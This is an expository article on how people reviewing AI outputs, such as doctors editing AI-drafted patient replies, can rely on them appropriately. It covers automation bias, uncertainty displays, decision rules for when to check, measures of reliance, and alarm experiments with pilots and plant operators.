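# Uncertainty displays and calibrated reliance in human oversight of AI outputs

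## What it means to rely on an AI the right amount

In human oversight of AI, a person called the reviewer accepts, corrects or rejects each of an AI system's outputs before anyone acts on it. Few reviewers can check every output with equal care, so designers have tried to help them with uncertainty displays, which show how likely an output is to be right, and verification aids, which make an output easier to check. Both aim at calibrated reliance, which means that the reviewer relies on the AI more when it is more likely to be right. Psychologists and engineers developed much of this vocabulary before today's AI, for autopilots, alarms and industrial control rooms.

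Some doctors now answer patients' written questions by editing replies drafted by a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye surgeons at an Indian hospital answered common questions about cataract surgery, some from scratch and some by editing a draft. One question was whether doctors put a needle in the eye during the operation. The drafted answer was no, but a surgeon changed it to yes because some steps of the standard operation use needles. Sending the draft unchanged would have been over-reliance, which means accepting an AI output that is wrong.

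The opposite error, under-reliance, is rejecting a correct output. Most obviously, it wastes time. The surgeons took 52 seconds on average to write an answer from scratch and 50 seconds when they edited a draft. They averaged only 28 seconds across all drafts because they left three-quarters of them unchanged, which works out to about 21 seconds per unchanged draft. A surgeon who rewrites a correct draft therefore loses all the time it would have saved. She may also make the answer worse. Colleagues who rated the answers without knowing their origin judged 14 of those written from scratch harmful, compared with 7 in the group that started from drafts.

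Under-reliance may be common in practice, though it is hard to measure. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, examined 1,570 drafts from Stanford's patient messaging system, of which clinicians had used 132 and discarded 1,438. A second language model flagged errors in only 307 drafts, so at least 1,131 of the discarded drafts had no flagged error. That count probably overstates under-reliance considerably, because the second model's labels fully matched a physician's on only half of the 100 messages the physician checked, and it flagged fewer messages than the physician did. Clinicians may also have ignored some drafts without reading them, so discarding a draft does not always mean judging it to be poor.

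### Trust and reliance

People can rely on an AI without trusting it, so the surgeon who sends the needle draft may not trust the AI too much. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the review from which most later work takes its terms, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person achieve her goals when the situation is uncertain and leaves her vulnerable. It treats reliance as a behaviour. In Lee and See's account, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to action only as far as circumstances allow. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or distrust it but use it anyway because she is tired.

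How much people say they trust an automated aid can differ from how much they rely on it, as an experiment for NASA showed. In *Automation*, Skitka had students perform a simulated flying task while an automated aid announced events and recommended responses. The experimenter told them that the aid sometimes erred and that the gauges never did. The aid's directives were correct 94% of the time, but the students later estimated about 82%, so by that measure they trusted it too little. Yet on the six occasions when the aid recommended something that the other instruments contradicted, they followed it 3.92 times on average, and only one student never did. The participants were undergraduates who also had to keep up a joystick task, so we can infer little about surgeons from the exact rate. But the result does mean that asking reviewers how much they trust a system is a poor way to predict what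 they will do with its next output.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on AI advice, makes the same distinction and adds a second, between compliance and appropriate reliance. A person who accepts every suggestion from a very accurate system will score well, but she is only complying. Appropriate reliance requires her to tell good advice from bad and act on the difference. Even a reviewer who does this well will sometimes accept a wrong output, since an output with a 95% chance of being right is wrong one time in twenty.

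Both confidence scores and people's trust can be calibrated. A confidence score is the system's estimate of the probability that a particular output is correct, and scores are calibrated if outputs given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other level. A person's trust is calibrated if it matches what the system can do. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared models' confidence with that of people who read the models' answers and explanations. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was much larger for the people, who mostly trusted the models too much on multiple-choice questions. The basic case for an uncertainty display is that a model's confidence contains information about its errors that readers lack. However, Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that current models are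 overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones.

### Misuse, disuse and the properties of appropriate trust

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley gave the two errors their engineering names, misuse and disuse. Misuse is relying too much on automation, which leads people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, which they say is commonly caused by false alarms. For example, suppose a fault occurs in one case out of 1,000, and an alarm catches every fault but also goes off in 1% of healthy cases. About ten of every eleven alarms are then false, so operators learn to ignore the alarm, even though its designers can truthfully call it 99% accurate. Parasuraman and Riley use a third term, abuse, for automating a task without regard to what is left for the human to do, a failure by designers and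 managers that encourages both misuse and disuse.

Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose navigation system malfunctioned while the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Their example of disuse is a group of paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit. In both cases, people used or refused a whole system, whereas a reviewer of AI drafts has to make that choice for each draft. If 90 drafts in 100 are right, accepting them all lets ten wrong drafts through, and rewriting them all discards 90 good ones. Changing how much she trusts the drafts overall reduces one of these losses but increases the other, so to reduce both she has to trust some drafts more than others.

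Lee and See's three properties of appropriate trust make this precise.

Trust is calibrated when it matches the AI's capability. If 90% of an AI's drafts are right, a surgeon who expects 99% to be right trusts it too much, and one who expects 60% trusts it too little.

Resolution is how finely trust separates levels of capability. Suppose the hospital replaces its drafting model and the share of correct drafts rises from 70% to 95%, while the share the surgeon expects to be correct rises only from 80% to 83%. Her trust has moved in the right direction, but it has poor resolution because it barely changed when the system improved a lot. The corresponding property of confidence scores is discrimination, which is how well they separate right outputs from wrong ones. If a system is right 80% of the time and attaches "80%" to every draft, its scores are perfectly calibrated but don't help the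 surgeon decide which drafts to check.

Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. Functional specificity means trusting the system more on some tasks than on others. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, one draft told patients to eat nothing for six hours before surgery. The surgeon who flagged it said that cataract patients usually have a local anaesthetic and need to fast for only two hours. A surgeon with high functional specificity would learn to doubt the model on fasting without doubting it on eye drops. Temporal specificity means adjusting trust as the system's reliability changes over time. The crew of the *Royal Majesty* needed this kind, so that their trust would fall when the navigation system failed.

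General information about a system, such as its average accuracy or the content of a training course, can improve calibration. It does much less for resolution and specificity across individual outputs, which a score attached to each output could help improve.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion instead of looking for and weighing other evidence. Skitka divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. A commission error is following a wrong directive without checking it or despite contrary evidence. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. In the flying task, students with the aid missed on average 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for students without the aid. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for those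 without it.

Medical software can also both reduce and increase errors. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a study of software that warns prescribers about dangerous orders, found that correct software cut prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect software raised them by 86.6%. Participants made both commission and omission errors. Expertise does not fully protect people from following wrong advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and inexperienced readers' accuracy fell to 19.8%. The suggestions were simulated and wrong unusually often, in 12 of the last 40 cases, so the figures do not apply directly to clinical practice.

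For a doctor reviewing AI drafts, errors of omission are harder to deal with than errors of commission. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a 32-year-old woman on an acid reflux drug who wrote about constant nausea. The AI's draft suggested that the medication might take some adjustment in diet. Her physician deleted this and asked whether she might be pregnant. The draft's problem was that it left out this question, and a display can't attach a confidence score or a source link to missing text. Most displays and aids therefore address errors of commission, and a reviewer who checks only what they mark could miss more of the errors they don't mark.

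Alberdi and colleagues object to the word "over-reliance" because they think it can lead people to misjudge the cause, and so to choose training or procedural remedies that may not address it, when several different mechanisms can make people miss what a computer misses. This is a good reason to use the term only for the outcome, accepting a wrong output, and to leave the cause open until an experiment isolates it.

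### Uncertainty displays and verification aids

The main uncertainty displays are these:

- A number gives the confidence score directly, usually as a percentage.
- Words such as "probably" or "I am not certain" give a rougher version, inside the output or next to it.
- Colour or shading marks the parts of an output in which the system has low confidence, such as single words in a translation.
- Charts turn the probability into a length, a range or a count of dots.
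- An answer set lists all the answers that the system cannot exclude at a chosen error rate, so that a long list signals doubt.
- Graded alarms and symbols sort cases into a few levels, for instance "possible" and "likely".

All of these displays show how sure the system is, and the reviewer has to take that on trust as well. A verification aid helps her check the answer herself. If the fasting advice carries a score of 60%, the surgeon knows to worry about it but not what the right number of hours is. A link from the advice to the hospital's own fasting protocol would let her find out in a few seconds. The two can be used together, with the display directing attention and the aid making each check quicker. An explanation that the model writes for its own answer resembles a verification aid, but *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* found that standard explanations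 did not enable readers to judge whether the answers were right. An organisation can also use the score without showing it to anyone. This is called deferral, and it means sending low-confidence cases to people and accepting the AI's answer on the rest.

### What the law expects of reviewers

Legislators have begun to rely on reviewers being able to do this job. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, including certain uses in education, asylum and criminal proceedings. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, interpret their output correctly and override it. The design must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a tendency to follow the system's output automatically or too readily. The article does not cover the opposite tendency, relying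 on the output too little. After a postponement, these duties apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026).

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) say they believe the Act's provision on automation bias is the first in EU law to name a cognitive bias, but they doubt it will achieve much. The duty falls on the company that provides the system, although the bias arises in the organisation that uses it, where working conditions matter as much as design. The duty also requires only awareness, which may help only in part. In an older experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, training people about automation bias reduced their commission errors but not their omission errors. Laux and Ruschemeier add that it would be hard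 to prove an overseer relied on a system too much, because a court would need to know what the right decision was, and for many decisions nobody can say.

Much real reviewing is done with little time and little ground truth, meaning a correct answer to score an output against. One eye surgeon left in a draft's advice that patients could wash their heads after one week. He would have told them two, but one week was "not completely wrong", and he is unlikely ever to learn which figure was better. Stanford's system carried 246,588 message threads in about three months, and every minute a clinician spends checking a draft reduces the time the draft was meant to save.

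## When a confidence display can help a reviewer, in theory

A confidence display can help a reviewer only if it changes which outputs she checks or how carefully she checks them. Every check takes time, even if it finds nothing, so the theory starts with a rule for when a check is worth making.

### The checking rule

Let p be the probability that an output is right, which a confidence score is supposed to estimate. L is the loss if a wrong output goes out, k is the cost of a check, and d is the chance that a check finds and fixes an error that is there. If the reviewer accepts the output unchecked, she expects to lose (1 − p) × L. If she checks it, she pays k for certain and still loses L whenever the output is wrong and she misses the error, so she expects to lose k + (1 − p) × (1 − d) × L. Checking is therefore cheaper when

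(1 − p) × d × L > k

Suppose a clinic needs 100 minutes to correct a wrong reply to a patient, and a check takes 5 minutes and catches 80% of errors. Checking a wrong reply then saves 80 minutes on average, so the reviewer should check whenever the chance of error exceeds 5 ÷ 80, or 6.25%. That corresponds to confidence below 93.75%. The 5-minute check saves an average of 8 minutes on a draft with 90% confidence, but only 2.4 minutes on one with 97% confidence. If an error took 1,000 minutes to correct, the threshold would fall to a 0.625% chance of error, and the reviewer would have to check almost everything.

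Weather forecasters have long used a simpler version, the cost-loss model, in which a check never fails. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applies it to AI answers: if an answer has a 30% chance of being faulty, review is worthwhile when it costs 20% of the loss it prevents, but not when it costs 40%. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, allows for imperfect checks by subtracting the error rate that remains after review from the cut-off. In the clinic's case, a check at the threshold leaves an error 1.25% of the time, so Lonkar's cut-off is 1 − 0.0125 − 0.05, again 93.75%.

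Reviewers can also choose how thoroughly to check. According to *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026), a stronger check is worthwhile as long as the extra effort is less than the loss from a missed error multiplied by the chance of an error the check could catch and by the increase in detection rate. Suppose a one-minute glance catches 20% of errors. The glance is then worthwhile when the chance of error is above 5%. Above 6.7%, the full check is the better choice because it takes four more minutes but raises the detection rate by 60 percentage points.

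A reviewer may also reject a draft without checking it. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) proves that, if a full check always reveals the truth, the best policy has at most two cut-offs: accept outputs with high scores, reject those with low scores, and check the ones in between. With the clinic's 100-minute loss and a five-minute check, the upper cut-off is 95%. If throwing away a good draft wastes 20 minutes, the lower cut-off is 25%.

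All of these rules assume that a check never turns a right output into a wrong one. Lonkar lists unnecessary changes to correct outputs as a separate result of review. Such changes raise the chance of error above which checking is worthwhile. If the clinic's checks introduced errors into 1% of correct drafts, and each of these errors lost the same 100 minutes, that threshold would be 7.4%.

### Why calibration is not enough

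A score that is the same for every draft cannot show a reviewer which drafts to check, even if it is well calibrated. If the clinic's AI is right 90% of the time and its display shows "90%" beside every draft, a reviewer who follows the checking rule will check them all.

Now suppose the display, still perfectly calibrated, shows 70% on 20 of every 100 drafts and 95% on the other 80. The average is still 90%, but six of the ten errors are now among the 20 drafts with low scores. Checking all 100 drafts takes 500 minutes and misses two errors, for a total of 700 minutes including the time those errors take up. Checking only the 20 takes 100 minutes and lets 5.2 errors through, for a total of 620. The display saves 80 minutes per 100 drafts because its scores fall on both sides of the threshold. If every score lay between 60% and 90%, the reviewer would check everything anyway, and even a display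 with good discrimination would save her no time.

Researchers often measure discrimination by the chance that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A display that always shows 90% gets 0.5 on this measure, the same as guessing, and the 70%-and-95% display gets 0.72.

Calibration still matters if the reviewer applies a threshold. Suppose the same two groups of drafts had scores of 98% and 99.5%. Discrimination would be unchanged, but a reviewer who believed the numbers would check nothing and let all ten errors through. If she instead had a fixed quota of 20 checks, she could ignore the scores' absolute values, check the 20 lowest-scoring drafts and do just as well as before.

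Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) conclude in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* that an AI with good discrimination, meaning its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, adds more to a team than one that is uniformly confident. They also cite earlier work by Li and Steyvers in which a less accurate AI with better discrimination could improve the team's results.

### One hundred outputs and twenty checks

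Reviewers often have time to fully check only some outputs. Suppose a reviewer receives 100 outputs, ten of them wrong, and can check 20 fully and glance at the other 80. In this example, a full check has an 80% chance of catching an error, and a glance has a 20% chance.

If she picks the 20 outputs to check at random, they contain two errors on average, and she catches 1.6 of them. She also catches 1.6 of the eight errors in the outputs she only glances at, for a total of 3.2. If a display helps her choose 20 that contain six errors, she catches 4.8 by checking and 0.8 by glancing, for a total of 5.6.

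However, a display may also change how carefully she glances at outputs, because a high score is a reason to relax. In Skitka's flying task, students with an aid missed far more of the events it failed to announce than students without one did. If the reviewer's glances at high-scoring outputs catch only 5% of errors, she catches 5.0 errors with the same display. If the display is also no better than chance, she catches 2.0, fewer than she would catch without a display.

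| Situation | Errors among the 20 | Caught by full checks | Caught by glances | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No display, random choice | 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Useful display, glances unchanged | 6 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| Useful display, weaker glances | 6 | 4.8 | 0.2 | 5.0 |
| Chance-level display, weaker glances | 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.0 |

With the weaker glances, a display has to put 3.6 of the ten errors among the 20 to break even, almost twice as many as chance would. Random choice is a low bar, since an experienced reviewer has some sense of which drafts look wrong. If she could choose 20 that included four errors, she would catch 4.4 errors in total without the display, and the display would have to put 5.2 among the 20 to match that. The example shows that an experiment which counts only errors among the flagged outputs will make a display look better than it is, but it can't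 show how often displays do harm, because the drop from 20% to 5% is an assumption.

A less accurate AI can also be the better one to review. Suppose an AI makes 12 errors per 100 outputs instead of 10, but its scores put 10 of them among the 20. With ordinary glances, the reviewer catches 8.4 errors and misses 3.6, compared with 4.4 missed when reviewing the more accurate AI with its weaker display.

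### Why human and AI errors must differ

The detection rate d depends on who is checking. If an AI draft contains the false claim that cataract patients must fast for six hours, a surgeon who believes the claim won't find the error, however slowly she reads.

A pair can beat the better of its two members only if they make different mistakes. Suppose an AI alone gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases right and a reviewer alone gets 85. If their errors are independent, on average both are right in 76.5 cases, only the AI is right in 13.5, only the reviewer is right in 8.5, and both are wrong in 1.5. A reviewer who always picked the right side when the two disagreed would score 98.5, while one who tossed a coin would score 87.5, which is worse than the AI alone. To beat the AI, the reviewer has to pick the right side in more than 61% of the disagreements.

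Now suppose that eight of the AI's ten errors are also the reviewer's errors. The best possible score falls to 92. To beat the AI, she has to choose correctly in more than 78% of the disagreements, because her own answer is now the wrong one in most of them.

In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) make this a general condition: synergy depends on each side being able to correct the other's errors. If the person always follows an answer that both sides agree on, the pair beats the AI when her correct overrides outnumber her incorrect ones, and it beats the person alone when good advice changes her mind more often than bad advice does. In seven clinical case studies, they found what they call a dominance trap, in which a much stronger AI discourages people from making the corrections that synergy needs. They also found that synergy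 was possible despite automation bias, as long as the two sides' errors were sufficiently unrelated.

How much human and AI errors overlap seems to depend heavily on the task. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) had people and image-recognition software classify distorted photographs. They estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between a person's and a machine's judgements, compared with about 0.7 between two people's. Combining a person's judgements with a machine's was generally more accurate than combining those of two people or two machines, but the advantage disappeared when the machine was inaccurate enough. A statistical model combined the judgements, so the result is closer to what a perfect reviewer could gain than to what real reviewers do gain.

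Language models' errors may be less independent of people's errors than image software's are, since language models learn from human writing. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compared forecasts by people and OpenAI's GPT-5 models. The human and model errors had a correlation of 0.96 on a benchmark of real-world events and 0.22 on predictions of social science experiments. Prompts that told the model to argue against the obvious answer, or to look for what people had missed, made the correlation negative in only one of 12 cases.

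Byun and Wilder's theory explains why this matters most for people who do not know how good the AI is. Someone who knows exactly how the AI's answers relate to the truth can benefit from any information in them that she lacks. Someone who doesn't know can be sure of benefiting if the AI's answers carry at least some signal and its errors do not tend to go in the same direction as hers. If they do, she can be sure of benefiting only when the AI is good enough, and her own judgement poor enough, to outweigh the overlap. Byun and Wilder regard this last case as a step towards automation rather than complementarity.

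People can also misjudge the overlap. A reviewer who based her view on the same guideline the AI learned from may treat the AI's agreement as a second opinion and so count the guideline twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls this correlation neglect. In its model, as the overlap grows, the pair outperforms both the human and the AI alone over a narrower range of AI ability. The range shrinks at the low end because the harm from double counting outweighs the benefit of a weak AI's new information, and at the high end because a strong AI does better alone.

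*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) summarises a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever performed better alone, the person or the AI. A clinic may still want its doctors to work with AI if it is unwilling to send unreviewed drafts and mainly wants the doctors to be faster or more accurate than they were without help.

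Another problem is that the reviewer usually reads the AI's answer before forming her own. Bansal and colleagues, in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), suggest showing the AI's prediction after the person's first answer, which would make the person's errors less correlated with the AI's. They acknowledge that this conflicts with speed. A doctor who must write her own reply before seeing the AI's draft loses most of the time the draft could save.

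### Measures of reliance

The simplest measures compare the reviewer's decisions with the ground truth. The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong outputs she accepts, and the under-reliance rate is the share of right outputs she rejects. Both are needed, because how often she follows the AI overall is a poor measure of her accuracy. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right in two-thirds of yes-or-no cases and a person who follows it in two-thirds of them. She scores 100% if she overrides only the AI's errors, but 33.3% if she overrides only its correct answers.

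Researchers also disagree about when reliance is excessive. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists several criteria, including accepting outputs more often than the AI is right, and accepting wrong outputs more often than right ones. Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 outputs right, and a reviewer accepts all 90 of those and five of the ten wrong ones. She relies too much by the first criterion, since she accepts 95% of the outputs and only 90% are right, but not by the second, since she accepts only half of the wrong outputs and all of the right ones.

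For numerical estimates, researchers use weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves towards the advice divided by the distance between her first estimate and the advice. If she first estimates 40, the AI advises 60 and she settles on 45, the weight is 5 ÷ 20, or 0.25. This measures only the advice's influence, since it would be 0.25 whether the true answer was 40 or 60.

Over-reliance rates have a weakness too: they do not show whether the AI changed anyone's mind. A person who accepts a wrong answer may have believed it already. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask for an answer before the advice and another after it, and count only the cases in which the first answer and the advice differ and one of them is right. They define two ratios:

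- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switches to the AI's answer, out of those in which she was wrong at first and the AI was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which she keeps her own answer, out of those in which she was right at first and the AI was wrong.

An experiment tested the ratios on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were fake. The AI was 86% accurate in general, but the experimenters chose 16 reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. Relative AI reliance was 29.6% without explanations and 38.9% with explanations that highlighted the influential words. Relative self-reliance was 71.9% without explanations and 69.5% with them. Only the increase in relative AI reliance was statistically significant, and only marginally.

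The figures do not support Schemmer and colleagues' reading of the high self-reliance as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. Without explanations, people switched to the AI's answer in 29.6% of cases when it was right and 28.1% when it was wrong, so they mostly kept their first answers either way. With explanations, the rates were 38.9% and 30.5%, which suggests a modest ability to tell good advice from bad.

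Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, separates this ability from a general leaning. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats the monitoring of AI systems as a task of this kind. For a reviewer, the signal is an error. Her sensitivity, written d′ and unrelated to the d in the checking rule, is

d′ = z(share of wrong outputs rejected) − z(share of right outputs rejected)

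where z converts a share into a distance from the centre of a bell curve, in standard deviations. Her criterion is minus the average of the same two z values. It is zero if she leans neither way and negative if she leans towards rejecting.

Suppose a reviewer rejects 80% of wrong outputs and 20% of right ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.7 and a criterion of zero. After a warning about AI errors, she rejects 90% of wrong outputs and 34% of right ones. Her over-reliance rate has halved, but her d′ is still about 1.7, so she has become more suspicious without getting better at telling wrong outputs from right ones. With ten errors per 100 outputs, she catches one more error and rejects about 13 more correct outputs. If a display had instead led her to reject 90% of wrong outputs and still only 20% of right ones, her d′ would have risen to 2.1. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) recommends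 this analysis because two systems can lead to equal accuracy while shifting people's criteria in different directions.

A shift in the criterion may still be worthwhile, because under the checking rule a reviewer should be more suspicious when errors are very harmful.

### Separating the two losses

A reviewer can lose by relying on the AI too often or by relying on it in the wrong cases, and neither rates nor d′ shows how much of her loss comes from each. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate the two losses by comparing her with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. They define her reliance level as the share of disagreements in which she follows the AI. They say she over-relies if she follows it more often than the ideal decision-maker would, which differs from using "over-relies" to mean that she accepts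 a particular wrong output.

Suppose a person and an AI each judge the same 100 cases. They agree on 80, getting 75 right and five wrong, and disagree on the other 20. In ten of the disagreements, the AI shows high confidence and is right nine times. In the other ten, it shows low confidence and is right three times.

The baseline is the score from always following either the AI or the person, whichever does better alone. The AI alone gets 75 + 12 = 87 and the person alone gets 83, so the baseline is 87. The benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker, who follows the AI when it is confident and the person when it isn't, and gets 75 + 9 + 7 = 91. Combining the two can therefore add at most four correct answers.

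A real reviewer follows the AI in 14 of the 20 disagreements, regardless of its confidence, and scores 85.8, which is 5.2 points below the ideal 91. To divide up this shortfall, Guo and colleagues calculate what the ideal decision-maker would score if also required to follow the AI 14 times. Following it in all ten confident cases and four of the others would score 89.4. The reliance loss, from following the AI too often, is the 1.6 points between 91 and 89.4. The remaining 3.6 points are the discrimination loss, from following it in the wrong cases. They divide both losses by the four points available, giving 0.4 and 0.9.

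If a trainer persuaded this reviewer to follow the AI in only ten disagreements, the ideal number, but she still chose them at random, her reliance loss would be zero. But her score would fall to 85, because the AI is right more often than she is when they disagree.

Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to help because they made people rely on the AI too much. People did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the lost performance came from accepting the AI's answers to the wrong questions. The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is unique, and the main method Guo and colleagues used can overstate what an ideal decision-maker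 could know, which would inflate the discrimination loss. A more cautious estimate led them to the same conclusions.

In an experiment by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their judgement, so no display could have made the human-AI pairs much better than the AI alone. In an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues on predicting whether defendants would be re-arrested, participants who answered before seeing the AI's prediction had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss.

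To measure either loss, researchers need the correct answer and the answer the reviewer gave before seeing the AI's. Most laboratory studies collect both. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people answered first and then saw the advice. When a doctor opens a message that already contains an AI draft, there is no record of what she would have written without it.

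## Simulator experiments with pilots, drivers and alarm operators

In a simulator, the experimenter decides when a machine will be wrong and can compare people who see an uncertainty display with people who don't. This is hard to do with doctors whose messages are drafted for them. Psychologists have run such experiments since the 1980s with pilots, drivers and people who monitor industrial alarms.

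An alarm is the simplest kind of uncertainty display, since a red light means only that a fault is more likely than under a green one. A flag on a low-confidence AI draft works the same way.

### False alarms and silence

People who have experienced many false alarms respond more slowly to the next alarm or ignore it, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. The effect depends on the share of alarms that turn out to be true. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) cites an experiment by Getty and colleagues in which people mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were true, but slowly when only 25% were.

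Many alarm researchers use Meyer's terms "compliance", for acting when an alarm sounds, and "reliance", for taking no action while it is silent. This sense of reliance is narrower than relying on an AI's output in general, so "reliance on silence" is a clearer name. In Meyer's account, false alarms mainly reduce compliance, and missed faults mainly reduce reliance on silence. With AI drafts, compliance would mean checking the drafts a display flags, and reliance on silence would mean sending the others with little or no checking.

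In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe compared the effects of misses and false alarms. They ran two experiments, each with 12 student pilots, who used a joystick to keep a cursor on target while watching a small traffic display for aircraft on a collision course. An alert that was right about 75% of the time helped them. Per 80 aircraft, it missed ten conflicts and raised ten false alarms in one experiment, and missed four conflicts and raised 16 false alarms in the other.

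The pilots who got more false alarms took up to about a second longer to respond in some conditions, as the cry-wolf effect would predict. But they tracked the target more accurately, probably because they could ignore the traffic display while the alert was silent. They were also much better at telling conflicts from safe passes, with a d′ of 3.38 compared with 1.89. Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain this gain, although a pilot who responds later sees the aircraft come closer, which makes the judgement easier. About 70% of the alerts were true even in the experiment with more false alarms. Where conflicts are rare, the share of true alerts may be well below half, and Wickens and Colcombe warn that the cry-wolf effect could then be much stronger.

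### Graded alarms

The designer of a two-state alarm has to trade missed faults against false alarms. In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed the likelihood alarm, which gives different signals for different probabilities of a fault. They tested it on people who were also performing a tracking task. Wickens and Colcombe report that the graded alarm improved people's handling of the alarms when the tracking was difficult, but did not affect the tracking itself. Only four people took part, so the result mainly justified running larger experiments.

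In *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*, Bustamante and Bliss (2005) found that people with graded alarms responded to fewer alarms overall, but to more of the true ones and fewer of the false ones. The difference was clearest when they had a lot of other work.

Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, examined how people respond to each level. They had 44 students run a simulated chemical plant, doing sums to order chemicals and deciding which of 100 containers to repair. Thirty containers were faulty. For each container, an automatic inspection showed either a green light or an alert, and the students had no other information about its condition. Every version of the alarm gave 68 alerts. In the two-stage version, all the alerts were red, while the other versions used two or three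 alert colours to show how likely a fault was.

| Alarm | Light | Alerts | Share that were true | Alerts acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Three-stage | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| Three-stage | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Four-stage | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| Four-stage | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| Four-stage | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

By these figures, students made about 22 unnecessary repairs with the two-stage alarm, about ten with the three-stage alarm and nine with the four-stage one, but the number of faults they missed did not differ significantly. With the three-stage alarm, the cry-wolf effect shifted to the yellow lights. Students ignored 40 of the 52 yellow lights, and about 12 of those containers were faulty. Students with the two-stage alarm ignored 30 red lights, about 13 of which were true alarms.

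Students with the four-stage alarm treated yellow almost like green. Wiczorek and colleagues therefore suspected that the students had turned it into a two-stage alarm with a higher threshold, and that the higher threshold helped them. A later experiment in the same laboratory supported this, as a two-stage alarm that turned red only for the more likely faults led to fewer missed faults than any of the other alarms. The alarm itself missed more faults than the others did, but people acted on practically all of its red lights. This is a reason for designers of AI review tools to flag fewer drafts, and only those quite likely to contain an error. The reason is weaker if a missed error does much more harm than an unnecessary correction, because the students lost the same number of points for either mistake.

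Student pilots in Wickens and Colcombe's experiments did no better with a graded conflict alert, which had a middle level, than with a two-state one. The middle level marked aircraft that would pass three or four miles away, just inside or just outside the limit for a conflict. When misses and false alarms were equally common, the pilots' tracking error was about 7% higher with the graded alert. When false alarms were more common, a graded visual alert slowed their responses to conflicts if the tracking was difficult. In four dissertation experiments with a similar display, Colcombe also found that graded alerts did not make up for the harm done by more false alarms. One possible reason is that the middle level covered exactly the cases that pilots found hardest to judge, so they still had to study the traffic display. Telling the colours apart may also have distracted them from tracking.

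### Checking an alarm against raw data

Manzey and colleagues used the same simulated plant to study what people do when they can check an alarm. The alarm went off for 80% of faulty containers and 40% of good ones. They varied the share of faulty containers from 5% to 81% between groups, so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of a group's alarms were true.

The share of flags on AI drafts that are correct would depend on the error rate in the same way. Suppose a display flags 80% of wrong drafts and 40% of right ones. If a third of the drafts are wrong, half of the flags are correct. If the hospital then buys a better model and only 5% of drafts are wrong, about one flag in ten is correct. Reviewers may then start to ignore the display, although it separates right drafts from wrong ones as well as before.

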